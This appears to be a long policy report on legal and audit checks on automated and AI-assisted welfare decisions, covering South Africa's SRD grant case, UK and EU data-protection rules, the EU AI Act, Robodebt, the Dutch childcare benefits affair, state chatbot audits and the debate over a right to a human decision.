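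Black Sash, a civil society group, challenged the lower limit in court, and the government agreed to raise it to R624. By March 2023 SASSA was approving 8.3 million of 14 million applications. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit.

### Why the High Court struck down the checks

In 2023, the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, asked a court to declare parts of the regulations invalid for everyone, rather than to reverse any individual refusal.

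This kind of case is easier to bring in South Africa than in the United States because South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance. The state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to fulfil that right over time, so a court can ask whether a scheme is reasonable without first deciding whether a particular person had a fair hearing. Twala quotes an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that a government defending such a policy must disclose its research and the alternatives it considered.

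Twala agreed with the two organisations on most points. Applicants for South Africa's other grants can get help at a SASSA office, and he found no good reason to deny this to SRD applicants, many of whom have no smartphone or internet access. The government had suggested that people in rural areas could borrow a phone from a relative or their chief, but Twala thought it did not matter whether a chief had a phone to lend.

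Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable because agencies did not update them regularly. The government wanted applicants to correct their own entries, which Twala called absurd, since the databases belong to the state. He criticised the bank check for ignoring why people had received the money. Some applicants share an account with relatives, and others have no account. He ruled that income means regular money from work, business or investments, so a loan or a one-off gift does not count. He allowed SASSA to keep asking about gifts and other help, as long as it does not count all of it as income.

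Twala also concluded that the state was using the checks to keep the number of recipients down and save money. The evidence was partly circumstantial. SASSA had kept using data it knew to be wrong, and the government had budgeted for 10.5 million recipients when it believed that 18.3 million people qualified. The National Treasury, which joined the case, said the checks existed to stop fraud and exclude people who did not qualify. An agency might also keep a poor check because it has nothing better. But the ruling does not depend entirely on the state's motives, because Twala separately found that the checks were unreasonable in excluding people entitled to the grant.

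The judge ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices, struck down the database and bank checks, and allowed new evidence in appeals, which the government had already conceded were too narrow. He gave the government four months to produce plans for raising the grant and the income limit, but let it decide the new amounts. The plans also had to cover paying approved applicants on time, since 10 to 15 percent of them received nothing in a given month.

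The two organisations had offered the court a narrower order on the bank check, but Twala struck the check down completely. Under the narrower order, SASSA would have reported within six months on how it could fix the faults, and would have ignored the bank results until the court was satisfied. This might have met some of the Treasury's concern that, without a bank check, the grant would in practice go to everyone who asked.

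### The appeal and the argument from cost

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the two organisations cited a 33 percent rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and a 99 percent rejection rate for appeals. They called these figures a "massive red flag".

Both numbers come from the litigants and need some care. In the High Court, the litigants had relied on a similar estimate of 35 percent from a 2021 research report. The researchers inferred it from officials' remarks that the unemployment data was one to two years old, in a country where people often move in and out of work. This is reasonable evidence that the problem is likely to be large, but it is not a count of wrongful refusals. The 99 percent figure is also difficult to interpret, because a tribunal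 that cannot consider new evidence will tend to repeat the database's mistakes and so would reject most appeals whether or not the original refusals were right. The figure is some evidence that appeals corrected few errors, but it does not show how many errors there were.

*Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports the government's case. Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and the Department of Social Development, said that the system holds about 15 million people and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that old data could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have it corrected. The judges asked why people who could not afford a phone should not get help at an office. Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes.

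Marcus also said that the changes the litigants wanted could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, and that the High Court had told the government how to spend its money without properly weighing this evidence. Cost matters legally because the constitution limits the state's duty to its available resources. Jason Brickhill, representing the two organisations, replied that the Treasury had presented the maximum cost, although his clients were asking for gradual increases. The R20 rise in 2024 cost about R2 billion, less than 1 percent of what the state was spending on grants.

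It helps to separate the cost of accurate decisions from the cost of a more generous grant. At R370 a month,

8.5 million recipients × R370 × 12 ≈ R38 billion a year

18.3 million recipients × R370 × 12 ≈ R81 billion a year.

Paying everyone the government thought was eligible would therefore add about R44 billion, without any increase in the grant. That is still a lot of money, but the state's own eligibility rules require it. The Treasury's figures are higher because they also allow for a larger grant and a higher income limit. The government's objection to judges making budget decisions is more persuasive when applied to those increases than to the checks. A legislature that cannot afford to pay 18.3 million people can lower the income limit openly, so that voters can see the change.

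Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had not ruled by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the SRD grant. The government has extended it to March 2028 and is holding back a permanent basic income policy until the court rules.

### Britain's Article 22C

Britain kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after Brexit, as the UK GDPR, and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The old rules prohibited organisations from making significant decisions about people solely by automated means, with some exceptions. The new rules allow most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, but remain stricter for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

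The safeguards are in Article 22C, which took effect on 5 February 2026. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Samiul Huq, 2026) lists the main ones. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights apply only if the decision was significant, relied at least partly on personal data and had no meaningful human involvement.

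The last condition excludes every AI-assisted decision in which the official plays a real part. The safeguards mainly bring a person into a process that lacks one, so they would add less where an official has already considered the case. The public authority also remains legally responsible for what the official decides. This reasoning is sound if officials actually assess the machine's advice, but experiments on whether they do have produced mixed results. The legislation is meant to exclude token reviews. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can further define meaningful involvement in regulations.

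DWP's checks on Universal Credit advances show how much falls outside Article 22C. An official reviews each request before refusing it, which probably counts as meaningful involvement. The model refers requests for review without human involvement, but a referral is probably not a significant decision, since the median delay is one day. Automatic approvals may well be covered, but few people will contest a decision to pay them.

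South Africa's bank check would clearly qualify if a British agency used it. The woman with the neighbour's grocery money could demand that a person look at her case and explain the deposit to them. But Article 22C does not require the agency to change the check, so it could pay her and go on refusing everyone else in her position.

### The Tameside duty to inquire

Britain's ordinary public law still applies to AI-assisted decisions, and courts enforce it through judicial review. Huq argues that the most useful part of that law for these decisions is a duty that comes from a 1976 dispute about schools.

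The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

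Lord Diplock, one of the judges in the House of Lords, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not informed himself properly, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a satisfactory selection without them. The duty to take reasonable steps to get the necessary information is now known as the *Tameside duty*.

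Later courts have kept the duty modest. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court said it is mainly for the authority to decide how much to investigate. Judges apply the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The missing information must be so important that the decision is irrational without it, so it is not enough that another inquiry would have been sensible. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that an authority with wide discretion has a greater need for the relevant information.

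Suppose a council uses a vendor's tool to recommend how much home care disabled people should receive. Traditionally, the council would inquire about the applicant, for example whether she can wash and dress herself. Huq thinks that if the tool materially influences the decision, the council should also inquire into whether the tool is suitable and reliable. How much it should inquire would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the tool.

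Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, also wants a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision. According to Huq, Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough and suggests that courts should review decisions more closely when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq sees no need for a new standard. In his view, an authority that relies heavily on a tool needs information about its reliability to make a rational decision, so the existing test already requires more inquiry.

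Huq and Craig would probably agree about a council that never asked how accurate its tool was. The harder case is a council that read the vendor's report of good results in another city but never tested the tool on its own applicants. A judge applying *Wednesbury* might accept that some reasonable council would have been satisfied with that report. Under Craig's approach, the judge could consider whether the inquiry was good enough given what disabled applicants stood to lose, and might well decide it was not. Huq can reply that the missing local test was essential, but then the result depends on whether the judge agrees. Huq's version is easier for a court to adopt now because it requires no change in the law, though Craig's would do more for people whose council had made some effort but not enough.

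Neither version helps much if nobody knows a tool was involved. DWP officials cannot inquire into a model when they do not know it referred the case, so the duty would have to fall on the department. A claimant would also have to find out about the model before asking a court to examine it.

The Court of Appeal has already used a different duty to require a public body to investigate its software. In 2020 Edward Bridges successfully challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. British public bodies must consider how their policies affect equality, and the court found that the force had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's refusal to share its data did not excuse the force. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, so this duty is easier to use against a secret system than a duty triggered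 by a mistake in somebody's case. The court also found that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

### GDPR Article 22 and the credit-score cases

In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR still gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The last exception is usually the most relevant to public bodies. A benefits agency that wants to automate refusals therefore needs a law that permits it, which is a structural check as well as a protection for individuals.

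Like Article 22C, the rule appears to exclude decisions that a person signs. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a low score to someone who was then refused a loan. It explained in general terms how its scoring worked but kept the weight of each factor secret, and said that it only supplied information to lenders, who made their own decisions. The court ruled that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe the customer no explanation under the rule, and the lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

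Later that month Austria's highest administrative court applied the same reasoning to an algorithm that the public employment service had developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers were supposed to make the final decision about what support to offer. The court sent the case back so that a lower court could establish how far the score determined their decisions.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score can itself count as an automated decision if the official who signs the final decision draws strongly on it, so a public body cannot escape Article 22 simply by having an official sign. But this test depends on how officials behave, which an outsider may struggle to prove. It also fits poorly with a system like DWP's, because an official who never sees a score cannot draw strongly on it.

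In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn about such a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not.

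If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the individual's interest in an explanation. National law cannot give secrecy automatic priority. This protects the individual better than *Loomis*, in which a Wisconsin defendant could check his data but not the calculation. However, the explanation still covers only one result. A customer may learn that a recent change of address lowered their score, but not whether the model is unfair to everyone who has moved.

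The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Act changed in July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What the AI Act requires of public bodies, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems more directly. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Some uses in policing, migration and the courts are also high-risk. AI that does only minor or preparatory work is exempt, unless it profiles people.

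The Act puts most of the testing and documentation on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system. A public body that uses one must also:

- assess the risks to fundamental rights before first using it, including who might suffer harm and what the body will do if they do;
- register the use in an EU database;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
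- monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it poses a serious risk;
- tell people that it is using the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

These duties cover AI-assisted decisions as well as automated ones, and they do not depend on anyone complaining. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slow progress in setting up the bodies that would oversee and assess the systems.

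| Duty or right under the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices, such as social scoring | Applies since February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Applies since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Disclosure of some uses, such as deepfakes and emotion recognition | Applies since August 2026 |
| Rights assessment, registration, oversight, monitoring and notice for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 |
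| Explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision | Unclear |

The last row refers to Article 86, which lets people ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them. White & Case note that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on its face the right has applied since August. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, so an agency could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

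Many older systems have even longer to comply. As adopted in 2024, the Act generally covers a high-risk system already in use only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by August 2030 regardless.

The amending law makes one kind of audit easier. It recognises that bias in tools for assessing applications can keep whole groups from public services, and it lets more organisations, including those that use AI built by someone else, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A European agency may therefore be able to test for racial bias before the Act requires it to manage such risks. However, it may still lack the data to do so, as DWP had too little data to test its model for bias by any characteristic except age.

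The GDPR's requirement to assess risky data processing in advance fills part of the gap until 2027. It already applies to public bodies and covers systematic profiling even if a person makes the final decision. But the assessment focuses on data processing, and agencies usually do not have to publish it.

### The single decision or the system behind it

Each of the three legal systems can examine both, though the power to examine the whole system is less settled in every case.

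| Law | What it examines | Does it cover decisions that an official signs? |
|---|---|---|
| South African right to social assistance | The scheme | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | One decision | Only if the official's part is not meaningful |
| *Tameside* duty | One decision, and possibly the tool behind it | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | One decision or score | If the official draws strongly on the score |
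| EU AI Act | The system | Yes, from December 2027 |

South Africa's approach is the broadest because it starts from what the state must provide, so it applies whether or not a faulty check uses AI. The AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover SASSA's bank check. But the South African approach depends on a constitutional right to social assistance that Britain does not have, and it was applied only after the system had been refusing people for years, while the AI Act, where it applies, would require an assessment before the first refusal.

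The remedies also differ. A British court that finds an authority knew too little about its software can set the decision aside, but the authority may investigate and then lawfully make the same decision again. If the Supreme Court of Appeal upholds Twala's order, SASSA will have to stop using the checks on anyone, including people who never appealed.

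## What inquiries and audits found in systems in use

Courts usually learn about a decision system through the cases people bring. An official inquiry can also question the system's designers and read the warnings they received, and an auditor can test the system before anyone complains. Australia and the Netherlands have both held major inquiries into automated systems that wrongly demanded money from people on benefits.

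### How Robodebt worked

In Australia, how much benefit a person receives depends on what they earn each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 the government looked for overpayments through what Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, calls the Income Compliance Program. Everyone else calls it Robodebt. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the official inquiry's overview of how it worked:

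1. A computer compared the yearly earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with what the person had declared while on benefits.
2. If the figures differed, the Department of Human Services told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be the whole year.
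4. If the average was high enough to reduce the benefit in any fortnight, the department demanded money back, and could add a penalty of 10 percent.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging credits her with A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 (an invented rate), the software calculates

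false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$5,525.

The penalty adds another A$552.50, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady wages are less likely to need benefits. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared tax and benefit records, and its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department set out to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year. It could do this cheaply because recipients had to disprove the debts themselves. Some needed payslips that were five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff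 left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

Counts of the people affected differ because they measure different things. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a study of fraud detection in welfare, reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business reports that A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts was raised against more than 400,000 people, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people. The notices alleged overpayments, though Gilman describes them as accusations of fraud, and the inquiry found that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". At least three people are known to have died by suicide.

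The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to Gilman, Robodebt cost the government a net A$2.37 billion after the refunds and a legal settlement.

### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful because the legislation referred to actual fortnightly income. LSJ reports that there is no evidence they told Human Services at the time, but that their department raised the problem in January and February 2015. A briefing to ministers then said the scheme would need new legislation. The March cabinet paper said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

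The department had another warning in trials in 2015, when only about 40 percent of the people it wrote to got in touch. It could have expected to use averaging on most of the rest. It launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the trials. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about averaging in 2017 and told ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

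Many people who appealed succeeded. The Canberra Times reported 431 cases from 2016 onwards in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that later set up the inquiry, said his predecessors could have appealed against such rulings or changed their policy, but did neither.

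The tribunal could correct one person's debt, but the department went on using the same method for everyone else. This is some of the best evidence that individual remedies do not control a large system. Appeals might have worked if the law had required the department either to challenge Carney's reasoning or to follow it in similar cases. That would be a good rule, but it would turn the appeal into a structural check.

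Existing structural checks failed too. In January 2017, after heavy public criticism, the department paused the scheme to fix some of its problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme and concluded in April that it was consistent with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during this investigation, and that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet paper.

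Recipients challenged the scheme in court, and in September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November, five years after its lawyers' first warning. In 2020 it cancelled the averaged debts and settled a class action, and the prime minister apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

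The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Some would make it harder to mislead an overseer, such as a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman and a log of what they tell the Ombudsman's staff. Others would require cabinet proposals to include any legal advice on whether they need legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget procedure and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Of the people it investigated, it cleared four of corruption and referred none for prosecution, partly because key admissions to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the other investigations prompted by the inquiry have also finished.

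The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. Agencies would have to publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. In March 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions in her statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

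Robodebt did not depend on AI, since anyone with a calculator could have reproduced the debts. It is therefore weak evidence of how often machine-learning models make mistakes. It shows how much harm an agency can do by applying one bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people with few staff involved. Like MiDAS, it did great harm even though it was simple enough to understand. Lawyers, tribunal members and academics saw the flaw but could not stop it. Rules that cover only AI, such as OMB's and the EU's AI Act, would probably not cover a scheme like this.

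### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch system was closer to modern AI. In 2013 the tax authority began using a model to predict which childcare benefit claims were fraudulent. According to Gilman, the model associated fraud with low incomes and ethnic minorities, and its data included whether a parent had a second nationality. People of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely to come under suspicion.

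The model selected claims for officials to examine, and much of the damage came from how the officials then handled them. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit. As many as 30,000 parents had to repay benefits and pay fines, often amounting to thousands of euros. In 94 percent of cases, the government could not show that the parent had meant to do anything wrong. The authorities also took more than 1,600 children from affected families into foster care, though this figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

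Parents could not find out why the authority suspected them or what was missing from their applications, and their challenges took a long time to resolve. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of parents in 2017. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, so winning an appeal was difficult even for parents who knew how to bring one. Officials meanwhile hid information about the system and misled parliament.

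A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, more than seven years after the model came into use. Gilman notes that the inquiry criticised a basic attitude of mistrust that rested on an assumption that 80 percent of recipients were fraudsters. An audit of the software alone would not have corrected that attitude or the repayment rule.

The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, won re-election two months after resigning, and the affair barely featured in the campaign. In Australia, Robodebt contributed to the governing party's defeat in 2022. Voters can punish a government for such a system, but in both countries the elections came years too late to prevent the harm.

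### Is the pattern general?

Gilman compares Australia and the Netherlands with Michigan and finds similar faults in all three. The data or code was wrong, and people received no proper explanation, had little chance to object, and had to prove their innocence. Officials then concealed the problems or defended the system. The software ranged from averaging to prediction, which suggests that how agencies treated claimants mattered more than the type of algorithm.

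However, Gilman chose these cases because they were large, well-documented failures, and governments seldom hold inquiries into systems that work. Some of their faults, such as poor explanations, may be just as common in systems that do little harm, in which case those faults cannot fully explain the disasters. Gilman also mentions failures in Denmark, France and Spain, and in India, where one algorithm declared several thousand living people dead and cost widows and elderly people their pensions. These examples show that such failures are widespread, but not what share of systems fail. To estimate that share, researchers would need to pick systems at random from a full list and test each one.

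There is also a mathematical reason to expect false accusations when fraud is rare. Gilman reports that the Australian inquiry found fraud in less than 0.1 percent of cases. Suppose that exactly 0.1 percent of a million claims are fraudulent, and that a model flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and only 1 percent of the honest ones. It flags 900 fraudulent claims and 9,990 honest ones, so

share of flags that are right = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%.

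The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. Gilman reports that American auditors estimated that fraud took 11 to 15 percent of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, mostly through organised crime. If 13 percent of claims were fraudulent, 93 percent of the same model's flags would be right. An agency therefore cannot rely on a vendor's accuracy figures from another programme or year.

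Some agencies have limited the harm by letting software approve claims but not refuse them. The Wisconsin unemployment tool that Ho and colleagues examined was trained on past claims and could either release a delayed claim or leave it for staff. Officials said it cleared the backlog in a month and nobody lost benefits because of it. Its mistakes could cost the state money but would not leave an eligible person without income. State auditors found that the agency had tested the model's accuracy only before launch, and the agency rejected their call for continued testing. The head of the unemployment division said the AI "made no mistakes", despite its estimated error rates.

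Automation can also fall short without harming many people. Connecticut introduced software in 2021 to prepare food assistance renewals, and the average time to a decision went up. Staff had too little training to trust the software, so they repeated some of its work. An agency that measured only the software's accuracy would have missed the slowdown.

### An audit of benefits chatbots

Ho and colleagues also tested systems that had not caused a scandal. They searched state unemployment websites for chatbots, found them in 25 states and asked each chatbot three questions. They counted an answer as helpful if it dealt with the question directly or linked to a page that did.

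| Question | Expected answer | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| How do I file for unemployment insurance? | A short description and a link to the application | 14 of 25 |
| What documents do I need? | A short description and a link to an explanation | 8 of 25 |
| Am I eligible if I quit because of health issues? | It depends on the case, with a link to the eligibility rules | 6 of 25 |

Most of the chatbots matched questions to a fixed set of answers. Georgia had said that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99 percent of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about which documents a claimant needs. New York's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, answered none of the questions. New Jersey's answered the question about documents with a notice that special pandemic benefits had ended, which could make someone think no benefits were available.

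Five states appeared to use generative AI, which composes its own answers. Their chatbots did much better on these questions, so the researchers gave them 11 harder ones. Indiana's and Mississippi's each answered 10 correctly, Florida's 9, Michigan's 7 and South Dakota's 3. None of the five agreed with a user who insisted that anyone unhappy at work could quit and still claim benefits, though Florida's only thanked the user and asked what else it could help with.

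They were worse at dates and arithmetic. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that a claimant's total earnings must be at least 1.5 times their earnings in their best quarter. It then told someone who had earned US$7,000 in total and US$3,000 in their best quarter that they had not earned enough, although the threshold was US$4,500. South Dakota's chatbot gave an earnings requirement that the researchers could not find in any public document.

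A wrong answer like Florida's could stop an eligible person from applying, leaving no refusal to appeal. American courts generally do not make the government pay a benefit because one of its employees gave bad advice, and Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat bad advice from chatbots the same way. Testing matters more for chatbots than for systems that issue formal decisions, because the people who lose out may never learn that they were eligible.

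The audit used only 11 questions, so a single answer changes a score by 9 percentage points. The tests date from July 2025, and AI models have improved considerably since then. The researchers also had no comparable scores for the states' phone staff, who are often the newest employees. Another team made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021 and found that fewer than 40 percent of the calls to unemployment agencies reached a person. A chatbot that is right most of the time might still be an improvement for someone who cannot get through.

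### The tax helpline that tests itself

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has for decades measured the accuracy of the tax advice it gives by phone. It set up a national helpline in 1974, and four years later a congressional committee asked government auditors to check it. Their first audit, which used a small sample, found that 87 percent of the answers were correct. When staff had passed the caller to a specialist, the figure was 79 percent, presumably because those questions were harder.

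Later audits used better questions and samples, and in 1987 the auditors found that 38 percent of answers were wrong or incomplete. The IRS disputed their methods and built its own system of test calls in 1988. The auditors checked this system the following year and found it reliable. The IRS still uses it, and reported that 90.4 percent of answers about tax law in 2023 were correct. The first and latest figures come from different tests, so their similarity does not show that accuracy hardly changed in between.

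The test calls also helped the government judge new technology. In 1989 the IRS tried out software to guide its phone staff in what to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy, but the auditors pointed out that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. OMB refused further funding until the IRS tested the software again. Few of the overseers in the Australian and Dutch cases had similar power over an agency's funding.

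Measuring accuracy does not guarantee a good service. By 2008 the error rate on the IRS helpline had fallen to 9 percent, but the IRS was planning for nearly three in ten callers to fail to get through. A helpline is also easier to test than a decision about benefits, because auditors already know the right answer to each question. But the helpline does the same job as the state chatbots, and neither the unemployment nor the food assistance programme has a comparable national system for testing its phone advice.

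### What the United States and Canada require

OMB's memorandum on high-impact AI, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to train the staff who operate these systems and to seek feedback from users and the public, in addition to requiring testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place and told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work.

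It is hard to tell how many agencies met the deadline. Brookings found that most deployed high-impact uses in the federal inventory lacked some information about risk measures. But some of those gaps may reflect waivers or poor record-keeping rather than missed deadlines.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, defines its scope by the decision instead of the technology. It covers systems that assist or replace officials, including those that only apply fixed rules, so it would cover a Canadian version of Robodebt. Before using a system, a federal department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The score places the system on one of four levels, according to how serious and how reversible its effects could be. All levels require notice and a way to challenge decisions, and the top two also require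 a person to make the final decision.

The Directive originally left out systems that departments had acquired before April 2020, and it does not apply to the provinces. Departments also fill in the questionnaire themselves, so officials could give misleading answers, just as Australian officials misled their cabinet by saying that Robodebt needed no new legislation.

Someone outside the department therefore needs to be able to check the answers and act on them. Just Security points to the information commissions that oversee freedom of information laws in many countries, some of which can hear appeals and order agencies to comply. It contrasts them with an American board that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The board's record is mixed, partly because it has a small budget and limited powers, and often struggles to assemble enough members to act.

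M-25-21 does not bind the American states either. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) reports that only a few states have a process for vetting certain AI systems, and that too many leaders discuss how to introduce AI before asking whether to use it at all. Australian government lawyers had raised a similar question about averaging before Robodebt began, when dropping the idea would have cost almost nothing.

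## Human review: the argument for it and the experiments on it

Canada requires a person to make the final decision in the most serious cases. This reflects a common idea that lawyers call a right to a human decision. Supporters of this right think a person should make every important decision about someone's life, or at least be able to review it. Critics reply that people also make bad decisions, and that a reviewer may add mistakes as well as correct them.

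### The case for a human decision

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three versions of that right. A right to contest would let someone refused Universal Credit by software ask an official to reconsider. A right to opt out would let them ask an official to handle the claim from the start. A right to exclude machines would keep software out of certain decisions. The African Union, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some version, often in ethics guidelines. *From digital rights to international human rights*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes an emerging human right, although lawyers disagree about whether digital rights can become human rights.

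Frank Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, argues that due process should include four things in all but the most trivial or routine cases:

1. a chance to explain one's case;
2. a judgment by a human being;
3. an explanation of that judgment;
4. a chance to appeal.

American courts already protect parts of this list even when little is at stake. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that even a pupil facing a suspension of ten days or less must be told the accusation and given a chance to answer it. Pasquale knows of no top court that has decided whether the listener must be human, but he thinks the requirement is implicit because courts developed these rules for people facing other people. That is weak evidence, since the judges had no machines to consider.

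Pasquale's better argument comes from the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who think that judgment in a democracy should be *role-reversible*, meaning that whoever judges could also be judged in the same way. A judge who jails a drunk driver could go to jail for the same offence. A machine cannot lose its liberty or go hungry, so it cannot grasp what it is imposing. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this matters even if human judges are no more accurate than machines. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) similarly argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, leaving even a correct decision to a machine can be unjust, because respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision.

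These arguments do not depend on the faults of present systems, so they would still apply if AI improved. But satisfying them takes more than having an official sign off on a decision. An official who refuses an advance on Universal Credit without knowing that a model flagged the claim is responsible for only part of what happened. Role-reversibility can also be weak in practice. Senior Australian officials with steady salaries, for example, were unlikely to receive a Robodebt notice.

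Pasquale also thinks that people should not be able to sign away the right. He imagines a disability scheme that offers an extra $20 a month to anyone who lets a program search their social media accounts for signs that they are fit to work. If the program finds such signs, the benefits stop and there is no appeal. Pasquale argues that the state should not tempt vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if some calculation shows them better off, though many libertarians would say that claimants should be free to accept. In *Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court stopped governments from writing unfair procedures into an entitlement itself, but a side deal like this could get around that ruling.

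### Aziz Huq's reply

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers four possible justifications for such a right in decisions about benefits and punishment, and finds that none supports a general right.

- **Accuracy.** Where there are plenty of past cases to learn from, machines often make fewer mistakes than people. American due process also does not promise everyone a correct decision, only a procedure that keeps errors acceptably low across all cases.
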